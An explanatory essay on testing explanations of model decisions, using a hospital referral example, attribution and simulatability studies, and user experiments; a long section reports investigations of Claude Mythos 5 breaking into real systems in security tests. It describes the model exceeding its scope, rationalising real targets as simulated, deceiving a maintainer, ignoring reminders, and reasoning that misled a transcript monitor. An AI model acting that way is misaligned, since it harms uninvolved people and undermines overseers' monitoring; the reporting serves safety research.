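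Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict which edits would change a behaviour, using the transcript alone or with an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder (which splits activations into labelled features). None of the tools improved its predictions or those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools' output sometimes contained a useful clue, but at other times it lacked the relevant information or misled the predictor. It nearly always included both the factor and the behaviour. But the NLA's text contained an explicit statement that the factor caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

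This is consistent with the NLA's success at finding the hidden motive in Claude Haiku 3.5, because that motive was not visible in the transcripts. In this case, a capable reader could already see most of the likely factors in the prompt and needed to know which of them mattered.

Bazzani and Mossing found the same weakness in a more controlled test. They gave Qwen3-8B a series of multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option 30 times and then marked a wrong one. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark to see whether the answer changed. They then had an LLM judge from the NLA's description whether the mark had caused the error. The LLM's accuracy improved early in the NLA's training and then levelled off, and none of their changes to the method helped.

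They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. That is plausible, because the activations come from a run in which the mark, or the relative's note, was present, and what the model would have decided without it depends on a different run. If the auditor can do that run, the best use of these tools is to choose what to remove. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation, with 5 to 15 edited prompts, at roughly $1–2.

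## How can an explanation be checked when the mechanism is unknown?

The hospital's auditor may get several explanations of the same urgent mark. For example, a scoring method might rank the fever highest, while the model's own explanation attributes the mark to the relative's note. If the auditor knew the causal chain, they could compare each explanation with it. Without it, they may be tempted to accept whichever explanation sounds most sensible.

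Plausibility is a poor test because wrong explanations can easily pass it. The fever and the patient's age would sound like good reasons even if the model had responded only to the note. According to Méloux and colleagues, Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that heatmaps of what an image network supposedly relied on could still look plausible after they had randomised the network's weights. A better check is to derive a falsifiable claim from the explanation and test it.

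### Predicting the effect of new edits

If an explanation correctly identifies what a decision depended on, it should help predict what happens when the input changes. When an explanation assigns scores to pieces of text, researchers often test this with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced the LDS in 2023 for methods that trace a model's behaviour to its training data, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues used it to test ContextCite.

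The tester makes m shortened versions of the text by deleting sentences at random. For each version j, the tester adds up the scores of the sentences that remain, a set called Sⱼ, and measures the probability pⱼ that the model still gives its original answer. With τᵢ as the score of sentence i,

LDS = ρ( (p₁, …, pₘ), (Σ_{i∈S₁} τᵢ, …, Σ_{i∈Sₘ} τᵢ) ),

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if the sums put the versions in the same order as the probabilities, and −1 if they put them in the opposite order.

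Suppose a method gives a score of 3 to the fever, 2 to the patient's age and 0.5 to the note, and the auditor tests five shortened letters.

| What remains in the letter | Sum of scores (rank) | Probability of "urgent" (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Fever and age | 5.0 (1) | 0.85 (1) |
| Fever and note | 3.5 (2) | 0.40 (3) |
| Age and note | 2.5 (3) | 0.55 (2) |
| Age | 2.0 (4) | 0.20 (4) |
| Note | 0.5 (5) | 0.15 (5) |

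Two of the ranks are off by one, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the LDS is 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 0.9. The LDS depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score would not change it. Scores with a high LDS therefore rank deletions well, but they may not be enough to calculate the probability of an urgent mark.

It can also hide interactions. The Shapley values for the fever and the patient's age were the same under the "both rule" and the "either rule". If we test these values on all four combinations of the two factors, the LDS is 0.82 under each rule. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that different patterns of joint effects in training data can also produce identical individual scores, and that predicting the outcome for each subset directly preserves more of those effects than adding up scores.

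The test is also weak because it uses deletions, often the same kind that produced the scores. ContextCite fits its scores to texts that have lost about half their sentences, and the LDS then tests those scores on more such texts. Family doctors don't send letters with half the sentences missing, so success on the test is weaker evidence about realistic changes, such as a letter reporting a lower temperature. A related measure, the fall in the answer's log-probability when the top-scoring sentences are removed, has a similar bias. If the tester removes only one sentence, no method can score better than deleting each sentence in turn, because the test repeats that method.

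In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) point out that the LDS also treats a low score as correct for a passage that supports the answer if the model had already learned its content in training. They instead measure whether the top-scoring passages are enough for the model to answer correctly, and whether it fails without them. With Llama 3 8B, ContextCite's top three passages recovered 63% of the accuracy that the full context had added, and removing them lost 50%.

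Trinh and colleagues also compared rankings of passages before and after fine-tuning a model on the relevant facts. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36–0.43 across four scoring methods, where 1 means identical rankings. They count this against the methods, because a passage supports the answer whether or not the model already knows the fact. But a ranking of what the answer depended on should change, because a model that has learned a fact may no longer need the passage.

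Explanations that make similar predictions can still differ on which attribute mattered most. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) fits a weighted sum of attributes to an LLM's choices and compares it with a judge that scores each attribute's contribution. The two agreed on about 77% of choices, but on the most important attribute in only about 61% of cases. Some of this gap is expected if there were more attributes than options.

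### Can a reader predict the model's answers?

If an explanation is in words, someone has to read it and make the predictions. In 2023 Yanda Chen and colleagues proposed judging explanations by their counterfactual simulatability, which is how well they help a reader predict the model's answers to changed versions of the input. Suppose the hospital's LLM says it marked a patient urgent because she had a fever and was over 70. A reader would expect it to mark a 45-year-old with the same fever routine, and the auditor can check by running a letter that describes such a patient. A reader can't predict anything from "I considered the whole clinical picture", though it may sound just as sensible.

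Readers can often guess a model's answer from the question alone, so an explanation should be judged by how much it improves their guesses. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore compares predictions made with and without explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) does the same with an LLM as the reader. Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 1,204 pairs of questions about the same Wikipedia passages. Given a model's answer to one question in a pair, GPT-5-mini predicted that model's answer to the other, first without an explanation of the given answer and then with one.

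| Explanation given to the reader | Gain in correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 18 to 24 |
| The highest-scoring sentence | 10 to 17 |
| An explanation the model wrote after answering | 3 to 4 |
| The highest-scoring evidence, reworded by an LLM | about 2 |
| The highest-scoring word | −1 to 1 |

Naming a whole sentence helped far more than naming a word, and making the explanation more fluent did not make it more useful. Reasoning written by Llama 3 improved predictions of Llama 3's own answers by 24 points, but it also improved predictions of the *other* models' answers by 18, so much of the benefit must have come from information about the passage rather than about Llama 3 itself. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, which would help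 anyone predict how a competent model would answer a question about the latter. A stricter test would compare a model's explanation with another model's. The results are also only indirect evidence of what the first answer depended on, because the second question was a new question about the passage and not an edited version of the first.

Karvonen and colleagues use a test closer to the auditor's question, in which a reader predicts whether an edit to the prompt will change a behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by at most 15. An AI investigator had tried the edits in the second group because they seemed promising, so a reader could not do well just by rejecting implausible causes.

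They also trained models to write explanations of their own behaviour, using the results of earlier investigations. These explanations helped weaker LLMs predict the effects of edits but misled stronger ones, because they contained confident, specific and often wrong claims about edits. A simulatability result therefore depends on the reader as well as the explanation, and results with an LLM reader may not hold for a family doctor.

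### Planting a dependence

Researchers can also test an explanation method on a model trained to rely on a factor they chose. The hospital could train a copy of its model on letters where every patient with a relative's note is urgent, then see whether the method identifies the note. It should first use removal tests to confirm that the copy relies on the note. It should also run the method on a copy that ignores notes. If the method identifies the note there too, its result on the first copy is not evidence that it can detect what a model relies on.

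Natural language autoencoders and activation oracles revealed planted motives and secrets but did not help with natural behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that one reason is that training a model narrowly on one odd behaviour leaves conspicuous traces. To find a model's secret word, for instance, an investigator can look for concepts that are active at the start of its reply but appear nowhere in the prompt. The causes of natural behaviours are often ordinary parts of the prompt, like a relative's note, and don't stand out in the same way.

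Planting a hint in the prompt is simpler than training a model, but it can make a method look better than it is. Karvonen and colleagues cite work by Peter Hase and Christopher Potts in which a training method for more faithful reasoning gained 35 percentage points on questions with planted hints but only 2 on a more general set of benchmark questions. Hostile instructions were probably also easier for ContextCite to find, since an order to ignore everything else has an unusually large effect if the model obeys it. Failing a planted test is therefore more informative than passing one, because a method that misses a strong planted dependence is unlikely to find a subtle one.

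A difficulty with natural cases is that a method may find the right cause even when the method wasn't needed to find it. Karvonen and colleagues re-examined four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente's team had explained with natural language autoencoders, including the switch to Russian. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

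An untrained network provides the opposite test, because any explanation of what it has learned must be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al.) describes how scoring methods, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses have all failed this test.

Méloux and colleagues trained probes to detect from the activations of BERT, an early language model, whether a film review was positive. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer. The researchers then trained probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and found no layer at which the real model was statistically distinguishable from the copies. Even a random network passes on information about which words it received, and a probe can learn that "awful" usually means a bad review. The original result therefore did not show that BERT had computed the sentiment.

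To make the comparison precise, the researcher chooses a number T that measures how well an explanation fits. For a probe, this could be its accuracy, and for attribution scores, their correlation with the measured effects of interventions. The researcher then runs the whole method on B randomised copies and calculates

p = (1 + number of copies whose T is at least as high as the real network's) / (B + 1).

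If none of 20 randomised copies does as well as the real network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. Some explanations pass this test. When Méloux and colleagues probed a small language model for the locations of places, its final layers did significantly better than randomised ones.

This control matters to the auditor if the claim is about what the model *learned*. Deleting the note would probably also shift an untrained referral model's output slightly, and a removal test would correctly detect this. But it would be wrong to conclude that the untrained model recognises worried relatives.

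Méloux and colleagues regard passing this test as a low bar. Their proposal to treat explanations as statistical estimates also requires the researcher to state which questions an explanation should answer, what forms it may take, and how to measure its errors. The best explanation e is then the one with the lowest average error,

L(e) = E[ D(q(C), Sₑ(q)) ],

where q is a question drawn from the chosen set, q(C) is the network's actual answer, Sₑ(q) is the answer that the explanation implies, and D measures the difference. For a score fitted to deletions, the questions are of the form "what happens if these sentences are missing?" The researcher should also report how large the remaining error is, how much the explanation varies with the data and the random choices in the method, and which rival explanations the evidence rules out. If several fit equally well, the honest result is the whole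 set.

More data may not narrow the set of explanations that fit. Suppose a network has an input X that is 0 or 1, two internal parts A and B that each copy X, and an output that is 1 if either part is 1. The explanations "only A matters", "only B matters" and "both matter" all predict the output correctly for every input. Preferring the simplest explanation still leaves the first two tied. But if the researcher forces A to 1 when X is 0, the output becomes 1, which refutes "only B matters". Forcing B to 1 refutes "only A matters" in the same way. Only a different kind of test, such as these interventions, could separate the explanations, and in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will do so.

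Méloux and colleagues argue that many of the improvements in methods so far, such as limits on the complexity of probes, have been statistical remedies under other names. This is their reply to the objection that better methods, rather than more statistics, will solve these problems. I find their reply persuasive for claims about what a network computes. They do not extend their framework to exploratory work, which looks for hypotheses rather than testing them, or to studies of what people understand.

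### Do lists of factors help people?

An explanation can be accurate and still be of no use to the family doctor. Researchers seldom check whether explanations are useful to people. According to the title of a 2025 paper by Suh and colleagues, fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI validate explainability with humans. Three experiments from 2026 involved people, but none had a group that worked without explanations, so they can show which explanations work better but not how much people gain from having one.

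Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how accurate a heatmap has to be to help people predict an AI's decisions in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* Their 200 participants saw curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes, according to whether one short stretch contained a peak or a dip. A heatmap highlighted that stretch, but for some groups the researchers shifted the highlighting so that it only partly overlapped the stretch. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's decision on 20 more. There was no real AI, so the researchers knew the correct explanation.

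| Overlap with the right stretch | Average accuracy (guessing gives 50%) | Participants who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The difference in accuracy between the top two groups was inconclusive, but the lower two did clearly worse than the group with perfect heatmaps. Even in that group, only 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the decisions correctly, and 11 of those 23 could not describe the pattern. People also judged their own understanding poorly. In the 55% group, 37% agreed they understood how the AI worked, although the group's predictions were barely better than guessing.

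Lists of weighted factors helped people predict a model's decisions better than a decision tree did in some settings, but not in others. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 people to predict how a small neural network would classify wines or mushrooms. Participants learned from a list of weights, a decision tree, or a mixture of the two, which they could see in some trials and had to remember in others. For mushrooms, participants who could see the explanation were right 78.7% of the time with the tree and 65.6% with weights. For wine, participants relying on memory were right 72.3% of the time with weights and 63.9% with the tree.

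Participants also tried to reverse the network's decision by changing one attribute. For wine, they succeeded in 43.6% of attempts with weights and 26.8% with the tree, while for mushrooms the success rates did not differ significantly. Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute this contrast partly to the relationships in the wine data being closer to linear. A list of weights may therefore be a good guide to a model that roughly adds up its factors, but a poor one when the factors interact strongly. Most people might do worse than these participants, because the researchers had excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension test.

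The hospital would also want doctors to notice when the model is wrong. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict hourly bicycle rentals, deliberately using too little data. They showed 42 people graphs of how each factor contributed to the model's predictions, and had them practise on 16 cases with feedback. On new cases, the participants' predictions were off by an average of 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model. But when asked in which range of a factor's values the model went wrong, they chose correctly only 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. A chatbot that answered questions about the model helped no more than a written guide.

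Kruschel and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have improved on the model by using common sense. For instance, the model predicted more rentals in high winds, which most people would doubt without looking at a graph. Doctors could likewise use their medical knowledge to correct some of the referral model's mistakes without learning that the model had responded to the note.

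## What did investigators find when they tried to explain one model's harmful decisions?

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that several of its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated while it acted against real organisations. Nobody could trace the causal chain inside the model. Anthropic's investigators instead read its reasoning, questioned it, re-ran it with an edited context and examined its activations. They published the results that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

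The test was a capture-the-flag exercise in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company's network. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the real internet open. It got online within about 30 of its 1,881 actions. By about action 70 it had settled on a plan to publish harmful software on a public service, and it published it around action 1,400. Fifteen outside systems installed the software, and the model went on to enter a real security company's live database. As is usual in such tests, it ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic's released models have.

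### The explanation that Anthropic withdrew

In its first account, on 30 July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Claude had regularly called the internet a simulation in its reasoning, so Anthropic concluded that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation. It regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and said it had been trying to disclose the incidents quickly.

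According to the July explanation, Mythos 5 attacked because it took its targets for simulations. If so, stronger evidence that the targets were real should have made it less likely to attack. The original transcript was not enough to test this, because it recorded only what the model did with the evidence it had.

### Reading the reasoning

The investigators mainly read Mythos 5's actions and the chain of thought it wrote between them. They classified how the model described the output of each action. In 72% of cases it treated the output as part of the simulation, and in 27% it did not raise the question of whether the output was real. It clearly labelled an output as a sign of the real internet only three times (about 1% of cases). At action 81, for example, it wrote that something "smells like the REAL internet". At action 82 it acknowledged that its plan would be wrong on the real internet,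 then decided that the internet was probably simulated.

The investigators also showed each output on its own to separate instances of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but something in the context of the run stopped it from doing so.

The contrast between 79% and 1% somewhat exaggerates the effect of the context, because the separate instances had to answer a question that Mythos 5 often ignored during the run. Mythos 5 had also been told that there was no internet access, which gave it some reason to expect a simulation, while the separate instances judged the outputs without that instruction. Anthropic's charge of biased reasoning rests more on what the model did as contrary evidence accumulated. It never systematically tested whether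 the internet was real, and when security companies' systems installed its software, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

In five places, Mythos 5 responded to signs that its situation was real by writing that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated. This looks like indifference to which was true, although none of the five steps was harmful. The method's general weakness is that models do not write down everything that influences them, as Karvonen and Marks's résumé experiments also showed.

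### Asking follow-up questions

For their second method, the investigators cut off the transcript at many points, inserted a question from a human and recorded the model's answer. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to the plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. This share had dropped to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the harmful software.

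The model saw more and more evidence of the real internet during this period, yet its answers moved in the wrong direction. They also changed abruptly when software condensed the long transcript into a summary (compaction). After the second compaction, the share of answers acknowledging a real effect jumped from near zero to about 40%, then settled around 30%. Changing how the context described past events was apparently enough to change the model's answers about its current situation.

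Mythos 5's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when the investigators described the question as a private note that the operators would not see. When it admitted some chance of harm, the investigators asked why it was continuing. It fell back on claiming that everything was certainly simulated in 56% of these cases, and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the probability that its target was real at 5%. When challenged, it called this figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less.

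Anthropic notes that contradictory answers cannot all be honest reports of the model's beliefs, but it found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading. The model may have had no settled belief, and may have produced whichever answer suited the question. The wording of the question affected its answers, which often differed between "What's going on?" and "Are you connected to the real internet?"

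### Resampling edited transcripts

To find out what the decision depended on, the investigators changed the evidence at two points and let the model continue from each. At action 58, Mythos 5 was exploring its surroundings and had done nothing harmful, and at action 67 it was about to commit to the plan. They edited the preceding output or inserted a new one to make the surroundings look more real or more simulated, then resampled five turns.

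At action 67, the share of runs in which Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88% when investigators added signs of a real system. The rate of out-of-bounds actions stayed near 45% with evidence of a real system, evidence of a simulated one, or no added evidence. In one run, the model wrote that it was seeing either the real service or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". The edits also made no significant difference to what the model did at action 58.

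This result is strong evidence against the July explanation. If the attack had depended on the model's stated belief, such a large change in what it stated should have changed how often it attacked.

The investigators also went beyond "might be real" by adding a line that said the connection led to a live machine on the public internet. With that line added, Mythos 5 never took the original harmful action, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Its decision therefore depended on whether the target was real, but only when the evidence left no room for doubt. The model may have been willing to risk harming real people and stopped only when harm was certain, which would be what Anthropic calls recklessness. It may instead have needed to be able to write that its target was simulated, an excuse the added line ruled out. The experiment does not distinguish between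 these two explanations.

The added evidence affected Mythos 5's answers much less than its reasoning, so conclusions about what the model "believed" depended on which of the two was examined. At the end of the resampled turns, the investigators asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. With the two starting points combined, it said they would or might in 17% of runs with signs of reality, 10% of unedited runs and 3% of runs with signs of simulation. The difference between 17% and 10% could be due to chance.

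Two other Claude models in the same series of incidents depended on different factors. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to its fictional target's. It wrote openly that the company was real, and further proof hardly changed how often it acted against the company (69% of runs without the proof and 67% with it). But a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and nearly all of those runs involved only reading. A note from the operator prohibiting access reduced the rate to zero. Opus 4.7 apparently acted because it thought it had permission.

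The other was an unreleased research model that, in the original transcript, stopped attacking a real company when it recognised the name. But when the investigators resampled up to ten actions from the same point, it backed off in only 5.5% of runs. It always backed off when they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated. So what this model wrote about its surroundings did seem to affect what it did.

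### The momentum hypothesis

Anthropic hypothesizes that Mythos 5 continued its course of action mainly because it had already started, rather than because of the belief it stated. To test this, the investigators inserted a user message near the points where the model took harmful actions, reminding it that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

| Model's own turns between the reminder and the action | Runs in which it stopped |
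|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One | 55% |
| Two | 45% |
| Three | 40% |
| No reminder given | 0% |

Mythos 5 usually obeyed the reminder if it was the last thing in its context, but often stopped obeying it after a few turns of its own activity. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the incidents with Opus 4.7 and the research model. It suspects that momentum also contributed to the biased reading of new evidence, which would fit with the model acknowledging harm less often as the run went on.

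The figures show that the reminder became less effective, but not why. The model's own actions may have made it more likely to continue, or the reminder may have lost influence simply because other text followed it. Placing an equal amount of neutral text after the reminder would help distinguish these explanations. Recency alone cannot explain what Mythos 5 responded to, because the signs of a real system at action 67 were just as recent as the most effective reminder but did not reduce the model's out-of-bounds actions.

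Anthropic acknowledges two limits of its resampling. First, the edits and the simulated responses to the model's actions could not perfectly reproduce the original environment. Second, each re-run started partway through the transcript, so the model may have been continuing misbehaviour already in its context. Deleting the relative's note after the hospital's model has written half a page under its influence would raise a similar problem. The 45% rate is therefore weak evidence of how often Mythos 5 would attack if it started the exercise from the beginning.

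### Reading the activations

The investigators' fourth method was to search the model's activations for signs that it doubted what it wrote. They used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into text, and the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word in a large body of text.

In sentences describing the surroundings as simulated, the lens detected words of uncertainty such as "probably" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar control text. The NLAs provided a more direct hint. Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulation at 234 actions, and for 44 of these (19%), an NLA description indicated that something was real, although the nearby text never raised the possibility. For instance, when the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, the description referred to a real one.

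The investigators also applied NLAs to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had said that its actions were harmless and its surroundings were simulated. In 103 of these (4%), the descriptions repeatedly referred to rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic acknowledges that this may be innocent, because the model was writing an argument for continuing and the descriptions may only summarise that text.

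Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own. NLAs can invent details, as Lek and colleagues found, and the lens gives only a score for a single word. It would also help to know how often NLAs describe something as real when a model is actually in a simulation. The resampling results also suggest that representing its target as real would not necessarily have stopped Mythos 5.

### Which results the investigators trusted

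Anthropic trusted the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Resampling and activation tools don't rely on the model's account of itself, but their results are sensitive to details of the setup and leave more room for interpretation.

That ranking is surprising, because the July explanation had come from taking the chain of thought at face value. Among the numerical results, Anthropic had the most confidence in comparisons between conditions, such as those from resampling, because LLMs had classified most of the outputs and no one could check them all by hand. A grader that is too lenient will probably be too lenient in both conditions, so the difference between them should still be roughly right. This judgement seems a better guide than the ranking to what the attack depended on. The model's reasoning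 suggested that the attack depended on a belief in the simulation, and resampling was the method that could test this.

The model's reasoning misled an automated monitor as well as people. Anthropic tested an LLM monitor that reviews transcripts after the event, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When the investigators removed the chain of thought and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

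### A separate incident in Britain

In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, also had an incident with Mythos 5 during a capture-the-flag exercise. This time, the testers had deliberately enabled internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that an error in the instructions had put the intended solution off limits, which made the task very difficult or impossible to solve within the rules.

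In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a software project belonging to people with no connection to the test, after permitted methods had failed. It also tried to deceive the project's maintainer, who did not accept the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what would have stopped the model. They resumed the run from a summary of its earlier stages and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. A simulator supplied the results of the model's actions for up to 50 turns. In separate runs, they asked the model directly about the situation.

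Mythos 5 needed about four additions before it wrote, more often than not, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Both investigations found that evidence could change what Mythos 5 said without changing what it did. In Anthropic's experiment, a single unambiguous line ended the original attack, but in AISI's, even explicit statements that the maintainer was real did not. Momentum could explain this difference, since the model in AISI's experiment had already prepared its attack and had up to 50 turns to return to it, compared with five in Anthropic's. But more turns also gave it more opportunities to attack, and Järviniemi and colleagues counted preparations as well as attempts. The two experiments differ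 in too many ways to show which explanation is right.

The summary may have contributed to the original attack. It described real people and systems with words like "persona" and "sim". The researchers replaced these words with neutral language before all their experiments, so the results show that Mythos 5 would attack without those labels, but not how much the labels mattered in July.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the model's arguments and listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's responses, was that the project contained a file meant for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 34% of responses, the model argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer must be part of it. This argument assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended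 solution.

The researchers see this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", probably in favour of completing the task. Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons more often than less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers also note that every invalid reason pointed towards a simulation. This is weaker evidence than it seems. The maintainer was real, so honest mistakes would also tend to point towards a simulation. A stronger test would include cases where the maintainer was simulated, to see whether the errors still favoured attacking.

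Mythos 5 was not the only model whose actions didn't match its words. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But the mismatch was clear in only three when the question was whether the maintainer was real. The finding therefore depended partly on how the question was worded, as it did in Anthropic's investigation.

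Anthropic called the British incident "a serious failure of alignment", as quoted by Constantin. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered it about as serious as the September case, though Mythos 5 had departed somewhat less from its task because it tried permitted methods first. The model was less likely to attack if it recognised the harm early, but it almost never stopped an attack once it had begun, as one would expect from momentum.

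Newer models attack less often. In 100 simulated scenarios that AISI built, Mythos 5 attempted the final step of an attack in 60% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped, but AISI cannot rule out that the newer models recognised a test. Mythos 5 considered in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so far more often.

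### Why training produced the tendency

Why Mythos 5 needed so much stopping is a question about its training. Answering it means asking what a model with a different training history would have done given the same transcript. Knowing what would have stopped Mythos 5 at action 67 does not answer that question.

Anthropic first checked whether biased reasoning was new to Mythos 5. It ran its models five times through each of 12 simulated scenarios designed to provoke such reasoning, and had an LLM grade the results from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 had a median score of 4. Most older models scored 5 to 7, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored 1. The tendency was therefore older than Mythos 5, although Mythos 5 had the worst record of severely harmful actions among Anthropic's production models in simulations of the incident.

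The investigators then searched the records of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. They found mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's attempts early in this stage and 2.0% late in it. In the most common form, the model argued that the automatic tests would not check for a violation. In about 0.025% of attempts, it excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that its surroundings were simulated. They were, and Anthropic suspects that so much practice in simulations may incline models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

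These habits did not become more common, which suggests that training did not directly reward them. Training could still have caused them indirectly. Anthropic suspects, for example, that learning to exploit flawed tasks makes models more willing to cross boundaries elsewhere.

The most informative evidence came from changing the training. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with a set of exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible and one without. It released the version without them, which employees had found much more usable. The investigators later took a copy of the model from midway through reinforcement learning and trained it with a broader set of such exercises. Its median score for biased reasoning was 2, compared with 4 for the released model. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's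 behaviour. But the experiment only shows that this training reduces biased reasoning, and the company found no definitive root cause.

Järviniemi and colleagues propose that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, whether or not the evidence supports it. They call their evidence indirect because they lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic, which had that information, found that biased reasoning did not increase during reinforcement learning, so its finding does not directly support the proposal.

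## When is it enough to know which factors mattered?

Whether a list of factors is enough depends on what a person wants to do with it. Without following the causal chain inside Mythos 5, Anthropic's investigators learned that a well-timed reminder of the task's limits usually stopped its attack. That may be enough explanation for someone who only wants to interrupt an attack, but it is much less useful to someone who wants to train a model that would never start one.

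### Contesting a decision

A patient may want to object when the hospital's model marks her referral as routine. She could show that a fact was wrong, for instance that the letter gave her age as 27 when she is 72. She could also argue that the model should not have considered something, such as a remark about missed appointments. For either objection, she needs to know which facts the decision depended on and what values the model received, but she doesn't need to know the arithmetic inside the network.

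European law is similar. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a significant decision about them is fully automated. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

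An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the company should disclose its formula, CK's value for each factor, and a year's worth of other people's scores so that CK could check her own. The Court of Justice instead held that CK had a right to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. The judges added that, for a credit profile like CK's, the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

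So even a complete account of the causal chain would not satisfy the GDPR by itself, but a well-chosen list of the factors the decision depended on might. Under the judgment, the national court decides whether it does. The words "actually applied" also rule out a merely plausible account, so a company that passed on an LLM's untested explanation of its decision would be taking a risk. If a company thinks the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

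Testing one factor at a time may not reveal anything a person could contest. Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone who has missed a payment or has been in their job for less than a year, and an applicant has done both. Removing only one of these facts wouldn't change the decision. If she learns only about the missed payment and proves that the bank recorded it by mistake, the lender will refuse her again. She needs to know that each fact was enough for a refusal, but she doesn't need to know the steps inside the model.

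The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person or organisation bases on an AI system's output, as when a bank employee follows a model's recommendation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people significantly affected by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not mention the system's internal steps. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

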